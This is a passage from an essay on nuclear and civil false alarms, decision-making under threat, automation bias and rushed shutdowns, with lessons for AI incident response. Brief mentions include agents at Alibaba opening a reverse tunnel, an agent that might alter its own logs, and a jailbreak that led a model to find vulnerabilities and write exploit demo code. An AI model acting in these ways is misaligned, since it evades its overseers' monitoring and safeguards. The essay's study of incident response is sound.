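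People still dispute how much Petrov's decision mattered. Sweeney (2022) writes in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* that he did not notify his superiors at all, whereas Smithsonian Magazine reports that he told them of a false alarm. According to Forden and colleagues, the alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, so others could also have reacted to it. The claim that he saved the world is also true only if the Soviet Union would have launched as soon as its satellites detected an attack, but Soviet planners had concentrated on surviving a strike and retaliating afterwards. Petrov does not seem to have made the claim himself. He made a good decision with poor information, and a worse one could have raised the alarm further up the chain of command, but it is much less certain that war would have followed.

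### 25 January 1995: the Norwegian research rocket

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a large rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. It looked to them like a missile from a submarine, which could have reached Russian targets within minutes. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said afterwards that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The operators kept tracking the rocket until they could see that it was not heading for Russia. Russia has published much less about this alarm than the United States has about its own false alarms.

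Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, much as a 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to tell each other about missile tests in the other's direction. The Russian government therefore had the information that would have prevented the alarm, but it did not reach the radar crew. Without it, Russia could resolve the alarm only by tracking the rocket for longer, which left less time for a decision. It is unclear how close Yeltsin came to considering a launch. Russia was on fairly good terms with the West in 1995, so he had little reason to expect an attack.

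### Hawaii, 2018: 38 minutes to take back an alarm

The false missile alert in Hawaii on 13 January 2018 began with a drill and involved no sensor. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gives the preliminary timeline from an investigation by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator. At 8:05 a.m., a supervisor at the state's emergency agency started an unannounced drill by phoning the officers who had just come on shift and playing them a recording. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also contained the sentence "this is not a drill".

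Three officers heard the call. The one at the alert terminal later stated that he had heard only the second phrase and believed the threat was real, while his colleagues understood that it was an exercise. The FCC's staff could not fully assess his account because he refused an interview. At 8:07 the officer picked the live alert from a menu that also held the test alerts, clicked "yes" on a prompt that was the same for both, and sent a missile warning to the whole state.

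The agency's managers recognised the mistake almost immediately, and the governor knew by 8:09. The agency cancelled the alert at 8:12, which stopped equipment from repeating the message but did not remove the warning from phones that had received it or tell anyone it was false. A correction appeared on social media at 8:20. The governor shared it at 8:24, and has said that not knowing his Twitter password delayed him.

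The staff did not meet until 8:27 to discuss sending a correction through the alert system itself. They had no template for one, and the Hawaii Department of Defense's *Preparedness Report* (2018) records that they first had to create an event code. They also called the federal emergency agency to check which category to use, which took 45 seconds to settle once someone answered. The correction went out at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. A Soviet missile could have flown from one continent to the other in less time. The staff had taken about two minutes to find out that the alert was false and about 36 to tell people.

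In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told a Senate hearing on behalf of the FCC that the alert had caused "widespread panic". But the people who took shelter were acting on the best evidence they had, a government warning that they had no satellite feed to check against. McGinnis also said, more usefully, that a second officer's approval would have stopped the alert and that an agency should send a correction over the same system as the original warning. Hawaii now requires two officers for every alert and keeps a correction ready.

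The American alarms of 1980 also lasted well after the people in charge had stopped believing them.

| Alarm | When officials first had strong doubts | When the alarm formally ended |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD test data, 9 November 1979 | About 1 minute | Under 6 minutes, or 8 |
| Faulty chip, 3 June 1980 | Within minutes | 33 minutes |
| Faulty chip, 6 June 1980 | About 2 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Hawaii, 13 January 2018 | About 2 minutes | 38 minutes |

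Some of the delay in 1980 was sensible, because keeping crews in their planes for half an hour does little harm and the false readings kept coming. The delay in Hawaii served no purpose and happened because nobody had planned for a false alert.

### Did the system work, or was it lucky?

Brown drew a reassuring lesson from 1979, telling Carter that "the system corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". Hart and Goldwater largely agreed about 1980. They blamed the electronics rather than the people, and believed the United States had never been close to nuclear war. They thought SAC was right to start the bombers' engines, since a real attack would have left only minutes to get them away. They were right by the reasoning behind action thresholds, because the precaution had little downside and was reversible, and many more decisions would have been needed before the United States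 launched an attack.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, argued against this reading in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the outcome depended partly on circumstances nobody controlled. If a Soviet missile test had coincided with one of the false alarms, or if relations had been worse, officers might have been more nervous and launched the bombers, or done something more dangerous. He also thought that blaming a cheap chip or a misplaced tape let officials avoid admitting that they had designed parts of the command system badly. He saw such accidents as normal in complex systems, and thought an organisation that believes its safeguards are foolproof will not learn much from its accidents.

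The details support Sagan's argument about design. In 1979 the same false attack appeared at several command posts, which looked like confirmation although all the data came from one computer. The posts could check the submarine warnings because the satellites and one set of radars reported to all of them directly. Data from every other sensor reached them only through NORAD, so a fault there could have removed part of the check. NORAD had also been sending blank attack warnings to test its lines, so a single bad component could fill in the blanks. GAO found in 1985 that false events were still occurring despite the repairs. Its officials told Congress that year that American forces had earlier come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

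The reassuring view also rests on a very small sample. Four threat assessment conferences that ended safely rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above about 53% per conference. Survivorship bias also makes the record look better, because if an alarm had led to all-out nuclear war, there might have been nobody left to publish the report. But this bias hides only catastrophic failures. Lesser ones, such as bombers taking off towards the Soviet Union, would have left plenty of witnesses, and nothing like that happened in any of these four alarms.

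Officers described at the time which sensors they checked and why the lack of detections persuaded them that the alarms were false, which is good evidence that cross-checking worked. There is little evidence that it would have worked as well in a severe crisis. The American alarms all came in peacetime, when officers had good reason to doubt that an attack was likely. The 1983 alarm came closest to testing cross-checking under real tension, but the independent sensor could not have helped in time.

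### What carries over to AI incidents

The most useful habit to copy is checking where each piece of evidence came from. Four screens fed by one computer are only one source, whereas Alibaba's training logs were an independent second source.

Tests and drills can set off false alarms. The 1979 alarm began with a software test, the alarm of 6 June 1980 with an attempt to reproduce a fault, and the Hawaii alert with a drill. AI developers constantly run simulated attacks and evaluations in which models are supposed to misbehave, so anyone responding to a possible AI incident should find out early whether one is under way. Developers can make this easier by keeping test traffic off live systems and labelling it clearly. A developer that warns customers about a rogue agent also needs a way to tell them if the warning was wrong, and it can write that retraction in advance.

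Other parts of the nuclear experience apply less well to AI. The officers knew who the enemy was and had a fair idea of what an attack would look like, so Petrov could reason that five missiles were too few for a real one. Nobody has an equally good theory of how an AI agent would behave at the start of a serious loss of control, so "this doesn't look like the real thing" is a much weaker argument. Unlike a missile, which cannot edit radar records, an agent with enough access might also be able to alter its own logs.

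Responders may also rely on another AI system to interpret the alert. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) argues that when AI is used in missile warning, people do not normally know how the system reached its assessment, so they cannot be certain it is right. The officers in 1980 could give reasons for rejecting what the display showed, and others on the line could check those reasons.

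American duty officers also had more practice than people responding to AI incidents do. The officers held more than 3,700 routine conferences in eighteen months, following set procedures with colleagues they knew. Most companies have handled very few serious AI incidents, and the people who need to talk to each other may work for competing firms.

AI responders usually have more time than missile officers, as Alibaba's and OpenAI's did. In hours or days, they can make checks that no missile officer could have made, such as interviewing staff or asking an outside company what it sees. But they have no known deadline like a missile's flight time, and an agent may have been doing harm since before the first alert, so responders who assume they have a day may be wrong.

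The largest difference between nuclear alarms and AI alerts is how often the threat is real. No Soviet missile attack ever came, so officers who doubted an alarm were right every time, and there is no record of how they would have treated a real one. AI incidents do happen, and the alerts at both Alibaba and OpenAI pointed to something real. Engineers who had learned from NORAD only to distrust alarms would have been wrong to dismiss them.

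## Judgement under stress and time pressure

The American officers who caught the false missile alarms worked in peacetime and followed a procedure they had practised thousands of times. The people who face a serious AI incident may be frightened, short of time and new to the problem. Research on decisions under pressure suggests how they might go wrong, although the evidence is patchier than the main theory's popularity implies.

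### Threat rigidity

The theory of threat rigidity, proposed by Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, holds that individuals, groups and organisations react to a threat in much the same way. They take in less information, and control passes to fewer people, usually more senior ones. Both changes push them towards the response they have practised most.

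Threat first narrows people's attention, so they consult fewer sources and consider fewer alternatives. An engineer who sees suspicious outgoing traffic might not check the calendar that shows a security test is under way.

Early hypotheses also persist, because people fit new information to the explanation they already have. Kamphuis (2010) describes a company in Iraq whose commanders mistook a large ambush for a small hit-and-run attack, kept to that view as conflicting reports came in, and sent their reaction force into the ambush. In three experimental studies of groups that disagreed about a decision, members who felt threatened held on to their initial views more rigidly than members who felt challenged.

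Authority tends to move up to people who can commit more resources but often know less about the system. Leaders also resist giving up control. The commanders in Iraq turned down valuable help from their battalion, and Kamphuis attributes this to a drive to stay in control.

Finally, people apply familiar routines to new problems. This can be the right response, which is why fire drills train people to leave the building automatically. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis* accepts that learned responses sometimes work, but finds that they are often harmful when a threat is large, unforeseen and new. A serious AI incident could easily be all three.

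Staw and colleagues based their argument on existing studies, so later tests of it matter. One experiment gave 27 three-person teams a complex planning problem and told some of them that the oxygen level might fall while they worked. The level never fell, but the threatened teams processed less information, discussed less and helped each other less, and their leaders became more controlling. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* also found that threats had the predicted effects in whole organisations.

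The main contrary result concerns authority and comes from *Group Decision Making Under Stress* (Driskell and Salas, 1991), which found that both leaders and ordinary members became more receptive to information from others under stress. The two experiments don't strictly contradict each other, since a leader can listen more closely and still keep control of the decision. But the result does count against any simple rule that frightened leaders stop listening. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed four decades of this research in *Old Habits Die Hard* and concluded that scholars had often applied the theory loosely. They consider it an open question which kinds of threat produce rigidity, and under what conditions. Threat rigidity is therefore useful for deciding what to watch for in a crisis team, but it is a poor basis for predicting what a given team will do.

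### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the climbing airliner for a descending F-14 fighter. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the crew's memories with the ship's computer records, and the two differ widely.

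The ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. As the aircraft crossed the coast, an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", in line with the ship's procedures. The crew therefore had reason to suspect the aircraft was hostile before they had much evidence about it.

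About three minutes later, the identification officer saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had pointed his equipment at the airfield when the aircraft took off and hadn't moved it since, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced a possible F-14 over the internal network, and someone put the label on the large display. One officer jumped up and told the captain that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the label stayed on the display.

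The ship kept radioing warnings, and nobody answered. In the last half-minute before the captain's decision, the officer reading out the aircraft's position said it was losing altitude. The captain gave the order to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of the possible threat.

| | What the crew believed | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | A military code, linked to F-14s | Only a civilian code |
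| Altitude | Falling as it came closer | Rising throughout, to about 13,000 feet |
| Timetable | No airliner due | Flight 655 was 27 minutes late |
| Route | Off the line that airliners normally followed | About three miles from the centre of an airway 20 miles wide |

The timetable error had ordinary causes. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the sailor who checked the schedule was working in a dark control room and had to allow for a time-zone change and a late flight. The ship also turned so hard to bring a working gun to bear that loose equipment flew across the room.

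The altitude error is stranger, because the correct figure was on the crew's consoles. The investigators consulted Navy medical staff who had studied combat stress, and concluded that the officer reading out the position had probably engaged in "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he was convinced the aircraft was an F-14, he unconsciously distorted the data to match the attack he expected. They also suggested that, as the aircraft's range dropped through 11, 10 and nine miles, he may have read out ranges that others heard as thousands of feet, or confused the two himself. Both explanations could be true, because people who expect an attack are less likely to question a mistaken number that fits one.

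Other crew members also remembered a descent. Several recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner reached only as it fell after the missiles hit it, so their agreement was weak evidence. The approval the captain got from his superior elsewhere in the Gulf was also weak evidence, because the superior had no data link of his own and relied on reports from the Vincennes.

Threat rigidity fits some of this well. Attention narrowed, an early hypothesis survived a direct challenge, and control passed to fewer people. But authority did not move upward as the theory predicts. The officer reading out the position, who sounded the most certain, thought the air defence coordinator was weak and inexperienced, and became the informal leader himself.

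Better information may not have saved the airliner. The investigators thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed their report, doubted that the altitude mattered much, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He added that the crew would have assumed the aircraft was an enemy even without the F-14 label. He meant this as a defence of the captain, but it is worrying, because if he was right, the crew of the Vincennes was prepared to shoot down almost any silent aircraft that flew straight at the ship during a gunfight. After the 1987 attack on another American ship, the Stark, the Navy had told commanders that they need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. Lowering the threshold for action was a reasonable response to that missed threat, but it made false alarms more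 dangerous.

A nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft, and its captain judged it was no threat. He considered its path, the lack of radar emissions, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and what had happened on earlier occasions. Two of his crew thought it was an airliner carrying pilgrims. The Sides is the closest thing to a control group, but its captain had an easier decision, because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and his ship was not manoeuvring in a gunfight.

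Before the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, its captain held his fire while his crew issued repeated warnings, and their reports to him indicated an attack. "Panic" therefore does not describe the incident well. But those with the authority to stop the engagement could still have glanced at the recorded altitude, which showed the aircraft climbing, and none of them did.

### Three Mile Island

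Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania made a comparable mistake, though they had more time and faced no enemy. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down within seconds, as designed, but its fuel still produced heat that the cooling water had to carry away. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, letting the water escape.

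A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed. In fact, as the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island explains, the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. (The same trap awaits an engineer whose dashboard reports that it has sent an AI agent a stop command, which isn't evidence that the agent has stopped.)

About two minutes in, emergency pumps started automatically and poured in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators cut this to less than 100 because the water level in a tank called the pressuriser was rising, and they had been trained never to let the system fill completely. The level was rising because water in the reactor was turning to steam and pushing the rest into the tank. The operators trusted the reading and took it to mean that the reactor had too much water, when the core was actually losing the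 water that cooled it.

There were many other clues, and most had an innocent explanation. One emergency procedure gave 200°F in the pipe below the relief valve as a sign that the valve was open, and the pipe reached 285°F. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, so the operators were used to high readings. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, with no way to separate the important ones from the rest, and one operator later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

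The valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes, until someone closed a backup valve behind it. In one account, an engineer who had joined by telephone prompted this by asking whether the backup valve was shut. In another, a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it. Either way, the idea seems to have come from someone who had not spent two hours working from the original explanation. Closing the valve stopped the leak but not the damage, because the operators did not begin replacing the lost water at a high rate for almost another hour. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had never cut back the emergency pumps.

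The operators were licensed and experienced, and the commission blamed their errors on poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room, not on panic. They fixed on one reading, kept an early hypothesis and applied a familiar routine to an unfamiliar problem, all of which threat rigidity predicts. But ordinary training can produce the same behaviour without much fear, so an investigator who finds these errors after an AI incident can't infer that the staff panicked.

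A similar valve had already stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut the emergency water. That reactor was running at only 9% power and they closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, so there was no serious damage. In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, one of the Davis-Besse operators writes that both crews did it because "we were told to do it that way". Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer and elsewhere recognised the danger more than a year before Three Mile Island, but nobody warned the other plants, which is the main reason the event was new to the operators at Three Mile Island.

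### Automation bias

A simple light misled the operators at Three Mile Island. People who respond to AI incidents may instead have an automated system that interprets the evidence and recommends an action. Psychologists call overreliance on such a system automation bias. It can lead people to overlook a problem because the system raises no alert, or to follow a wrong alert without checking it, which in an AI incident would cause needless shutdowns.

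*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that she, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. They gave 80 students a simulated flying task that involved keeping a moving target centred, watching four gauges and responding to points on a map. Half the students also had a computer aid that told them when to act. The researchers told this group that the gauges were always accurate but that the aid could be wrong.

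The aid failed to flag six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 41% of these events, compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges. The aid also gave six false instructions, and the students followed 65% of them, although the gauges showed they were wrong. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

The students probably failed to check the aid because the target kept them busy. Blind faith doesn't explain it, since they guessed on average that the aid was right only about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time. The aid also helped overall, as students who had it responded correctly to about 89 events in 100, against 84 for the others. Taking it away would have prevented one kind of error but caused a larger number of another kind.

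Professional pilots did no better with a false fire warning. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes a simulator trial in which researchers reminded pilots that they had five other indicators of an engine fire. When the computer falsely reported a fire, virtually all of them shut down an engine. Yet the same pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

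More recent experiments have used AI advice and much larger samples. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile. Most then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of switching after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Trust in AI seems to rise with a little knowledge and then fall as people learn more. But the differences are modest, very few people were at the top of the scale, and the advice was right or wrong at random, so switching was not always a mistake.

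In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the task in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, and looked at the easier rounds, where a careful person could verify the answer.

| Share of trials with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
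| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They were also more willing to switch when the adviser had been extensively tested, whereas the public barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Kahn and colleagues suggest military training may be the reason, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, scoring 77% during practice, while the public scored 52%, which is close to guessing. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment for this, though cadets differ from other young people in many ways besides training.

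The larger error in both groups was rejecting correct advice, and whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not help them accept good advice. Some cadets may have been confident in their first answer, which resembles the persistence of early hypotheses. If this carries over to AI incidents, training staff only to be sceptical of automated alerts could leave them just as likely to dismiss a real one.

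Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a case of this second error, saying the crew rejected their combat system's correct identification of an airliner. The Navy's investigation doesn't support that. The system, AEGIS, could not identify aircraft types, but it recorded the airliner's altitude and code correctly, and the crew misread or misreported them.

The students followed false advice far more often than the cadets or the public did. This may be because Skitka's students had other work to do and an aid that was nearly always right, whereas the people identifying aircraft had one task and had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. An engineer handling alerts with a reliable AI assistant works in conditions much closer to the students'. Asking engineers to record their own view before they read the assistant's might help, although it could also make them slower to accept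 a correction. None of these experiments involved staff overseeing AI agents, so we don't know how large the effect would be in that work.

### Expertise and fast decisions

People can still judge well under pressure. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult decisions and found that they seldom compared options. A commander recognised a fire as a familiar kind, which brought to mind what to look for, what should happen next and an action that usually worked. He then imagined carrying it out and, if he foresaw no problem, acted. If he did foresee one, he adjusted the plan or moved on to another. Klein called this the recognition-primed decision model.

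The model explains how an expert can decide well in seconds. It also includes a safeguard, because the commander should realise he has misjudged the fire if it does not behave as he expects. The crew of the Vincennes lost this safeguard because they misperceived the evidence that should have surprised them. The model also rests largely on experts' own accounts of their decisions, which reveal more about how they think than about how often they are right.

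Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for studying errors of intuition, to establish when expert intuition deserves trust. They agreed that it does when the situation offers reliable cues and the person has had enough practice with feedback to learn them. Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. An expert may feel just as confident about an AI failure that nobody has seen before, even though it meets neither condition.

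Experience does not reliably protect people against automation bias either. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, found that both novices and experts become complacent when handling several tasks at once, and that simple practice does not fix this. Wrong suggestions from software have made radiologists of every experience level less accurate at reading mammograms.

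Rehearsal may still help with new events if it teaches people how to work together as well as what to recognise. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) argues that crew resource management, the training airlines use to get junior crew to speak up and captains to listen, can reduce rigid responses. The argument draws on theory and earlier findings rather than a trial with AI incidents, but it addresses what went wrong on the Vincennes, where an officer voiced doubt and nobody followed it up. A team can practise asking what else would explain an alert, or assigning one person to check the raw data, without knowing what the next incident will be.

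Most AI incidents will also be partly familiar. A security engineer at Alibaba would have recognised a reverse tunnel at once and known how to cut it off. The engineer would also have had reason to suspect an intruder, since intruders usually open such tunnels, and the team did at first suspect an ordinary security problem. Experienced responders can therefore take a sound first action while misunderstanding the cause, which does little harm as long as the action is easy to undo and doesn't depend on who is to blame.

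## Rushed shutdowns

A hasty shutdown can do harm of its own, and some of that harm lasts well after the system is running again, so switching the system back on may not fully undo the shutdown. When an agent is doing damage, though, stopping it may be the only thing that helps.

### What a stop can break

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to screen card payments for fraud. The agent starts rejecting payments for no obvious reason, and a manager orders every AI system in the bank shut down.

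A rushed shutdown first harms whatever depended on the agent. If a bank's payment system waits for the agent's approval and nobody has planned for its absence, either all payments stop or all of them go through unscreened. A bank that has never rehearsed a shutdown may not know which to expect. The shutdown can also interrupt the agent partway through a task, such as a transfer in which it has debited one account but not yet credited the other.

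Staff then look for a substitute, such as an older model, a competitor's product or a spreadsheet, which they have tested less and may not be monitoring. If the substitute is worse at spotting fraud than the faulty agent, the shutdown adds to the bank's losses.

A shutdown can also destroy evidence. A running machine holds information in memory that it never writes to disk, such as which programs are active and which outside computers they are connected to. For an AI agent, this may include the text it was working from, which could be the best clue to what it was doing. Cutting the power erases this information. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, therefore advises victims of ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays) to disconnect infected machines from the network, and to power them down only if that isn't possible. The bank manager's order might erase the only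 record of whether the agent had malfunctioned or an intruder was steering it.

The shutdown order also affected systems that had nothing wrong with them. People in a hurry use whatever switch they have, which may turn off a whole service or network when only one small part is faulty.

Restarting usually takes longer than stopping. Staff have to clear a backlog, repair half-finished work and reconnect services in the right order. Someone also has to approve the restart, which is a harder decision than ordering the stop. A manager can order a stop on a suspicion, but whoever approves the restart needs to be fairly sure that the suspicion was wrong or the fault is fixed, and will probably be blamed if the problem comes back.

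### The Colonial Pipeline, May 2021

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee of Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note on a company computer. The company's 5,500 miles of pipeline carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Joseph Blount, its chief executive, told a Senate committee a month later that staff began shutting the pipeline down at about 5:55 and had finished by 6:10.

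The attackers had got into the company's business computers. The shutdown was meant to protect the computers that control the pipeline, but investigators found no sign that the attackers had reached them. Blount argued that nobody could have known this at six in the morning, and that an intruder in the control system could have done physical damage. Press reports at the time suggested that the company also stopped the pipeline because it could not bill its customers properly while its business computers were down.

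The shutdown does not look like panic, given what the staff knew. They had firm evidence of an attack, and ruling out an intruder in the control system takes days. They were much less prepared to restart the pipeline. Colonial restarted it on the evening of 12 May and warned that deliveries would take several more days to return to normal, partly because fuel moves through the pipe at only about five miles an hour. In 2022 the federal pipeline regulator proposed fining Colonial nearly $1 million. It alleged, among other things, that the company had not planned adequately for a manual shutdown and restart, and that this had made the national effects worse.

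Meanwhile, drivers had heard that fuel might run short. According to GasBuddy, which tracks fuel prices, about 71% of filling stations in Charlotte, North Carolina, were out of fuel on 11 May. In Washington, DC, the figure reached about 87% on 14 May, two days after the pipeline had restarted. The average national price passed $3 a gallon for the first time since 2014. Some stations ran out even in Florida, which gets most of its fuel by sea.

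Most of the drivers were probably being sensible, though newspapers called this panic buying. Someone who expects the stations to be empty tomorrow has a good reason to fill up today, and if enough people do that, the stations run out today. The shortage therefore depended partly on what people thought the shutdown meant, which the company's engineers could not control.

### The order of 12 June 2026

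The best-documented abrupt shutdown of an AI system began with a government order. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations, which used it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Three days after the release, both were offline for everyone.

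The reported trigger was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found one in Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that their method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Amazon promptly told Anthropic. The finding then reached the government almost by accident, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. It may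 have been less accidental than this account suggests, because *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

Like the crew of the Vincennes, officials were already expecting trouble when they received an ambiguous signal. They had recently clashed with Anthropic over access to Mythos for a foreign telecoms company they suspected of links to China. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 was released.

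Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the fullest timeline of the next day. At least five other companies had also called senior officials by Friday morning. According to a source at Anthropic, the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", but gave no details. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after that deadline, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

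### Why a bar on foreigners stopped everyone

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, but did not tell the company to switch anything off. The requirement covered foreign nationals abroad, in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. US export rules allow this because they can treat releasing a technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

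The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities in real time. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had warned of criminal and civil penalties for breaking the rule. The company could be sure of complying only by suspending both models for all users, including the Americans the letter allowed to use them.

The result can't have surprised officials much. If the Anthropic source is right about the 1 p.m. call, the government had already asked for both models to be taken down completely, and the licence rule brought that about by evening after the request had failed.

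The legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It is also doubtful whether a company "releases" a technology when it answers a user's prompt, because the user never sees the model itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes export controls on AI models, and on providing access to them, as unprecedented.

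### Two accounts of the same day

Officials and Anthropic disagree about most of the important points. David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the government's version on the record. Much of the other information comes from unnamed people on each side.

| | Officials | Anthropic, or people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| The release | Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway | The government knew about the release and approved it |
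| The notice | Officials spent hours asking the company to act | The company got 90 minutes and no details |
| The jailbreak | It unlocked dangerous hacking abilities | It was minor, and other models could do the same |
| The response | Dario Amodei, the chief executive, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, so the order was a last resort | The company never refused to resolve the issue |

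Some of these statements are compatible. Almost three hours passed between the deadline and the letter, so there could have been both a sudden ultimatum and a long argument. Amodei could also have declined to withdraw Fable 5 and still been willing to work on the flaw. He had several calls with senior officials and argued that the bypass was narrow. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking recalls the company's first position as "this is not a real issue".

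The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of how serious the jailbreak was. The company later tested whether other models could reproduce the technique's results. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic lists could write the same demonstration code, including Haiku 4.5, one of its own older and weaker models. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending a system would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

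Neither piece of evidence is fully independent, because Anthropic ran the tests and chose to show Moussouris the report. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, have since examined both the June and current safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. This would be stronger evidence if CAISI had said it directly. The government may also have known something it did not share. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It is unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic says the White House never raised this suspicion with the company.

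### What the stop cost

There is no good estimate of how much harm the shutdown did overall. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, and a British MP, Al Carns, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. But the model was three days old, so few organisations could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models kept running, and most organisations could go back to whatever they had used the week before.

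The loss of Mythos 5 probably mattered more. The order was meant to protect against cyberattacks, but it took the tool away from some defenders who used it to find weaknesses before attackers did. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the removal "stunted" the cyber capabilities of American allies.

Customers who moved to other models did not necessarily move to safer ones. Anthropic said earlier tests had shown that Fable 5's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any model before it. If so, the order pushed people towards products that could produce everything in Amazon's report and had weaker protection against misuse. An attacker who wanted that information could have used those products too.

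The political reaction went well beyond Anthropic's customers. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls another country's infrastructure can unplug it. Politicians elsewhere in Europe renewed their calls for AI that no foreign government could switch off. Investors worried too. A Deutsche Bank strategist quoted in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) thought the restrictions would be bad news for US technology firms if they proved more than "a temporary blip".

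### Two and a half weeks to switch back on

Anthropic took less than five hours to comply with the letter. Getting the models back took until 1 July.

Its technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, partly because officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts think are impossible for any current model. The original letter had not explained the government's specific concern, so it was also hard to say what would count as fixing it.

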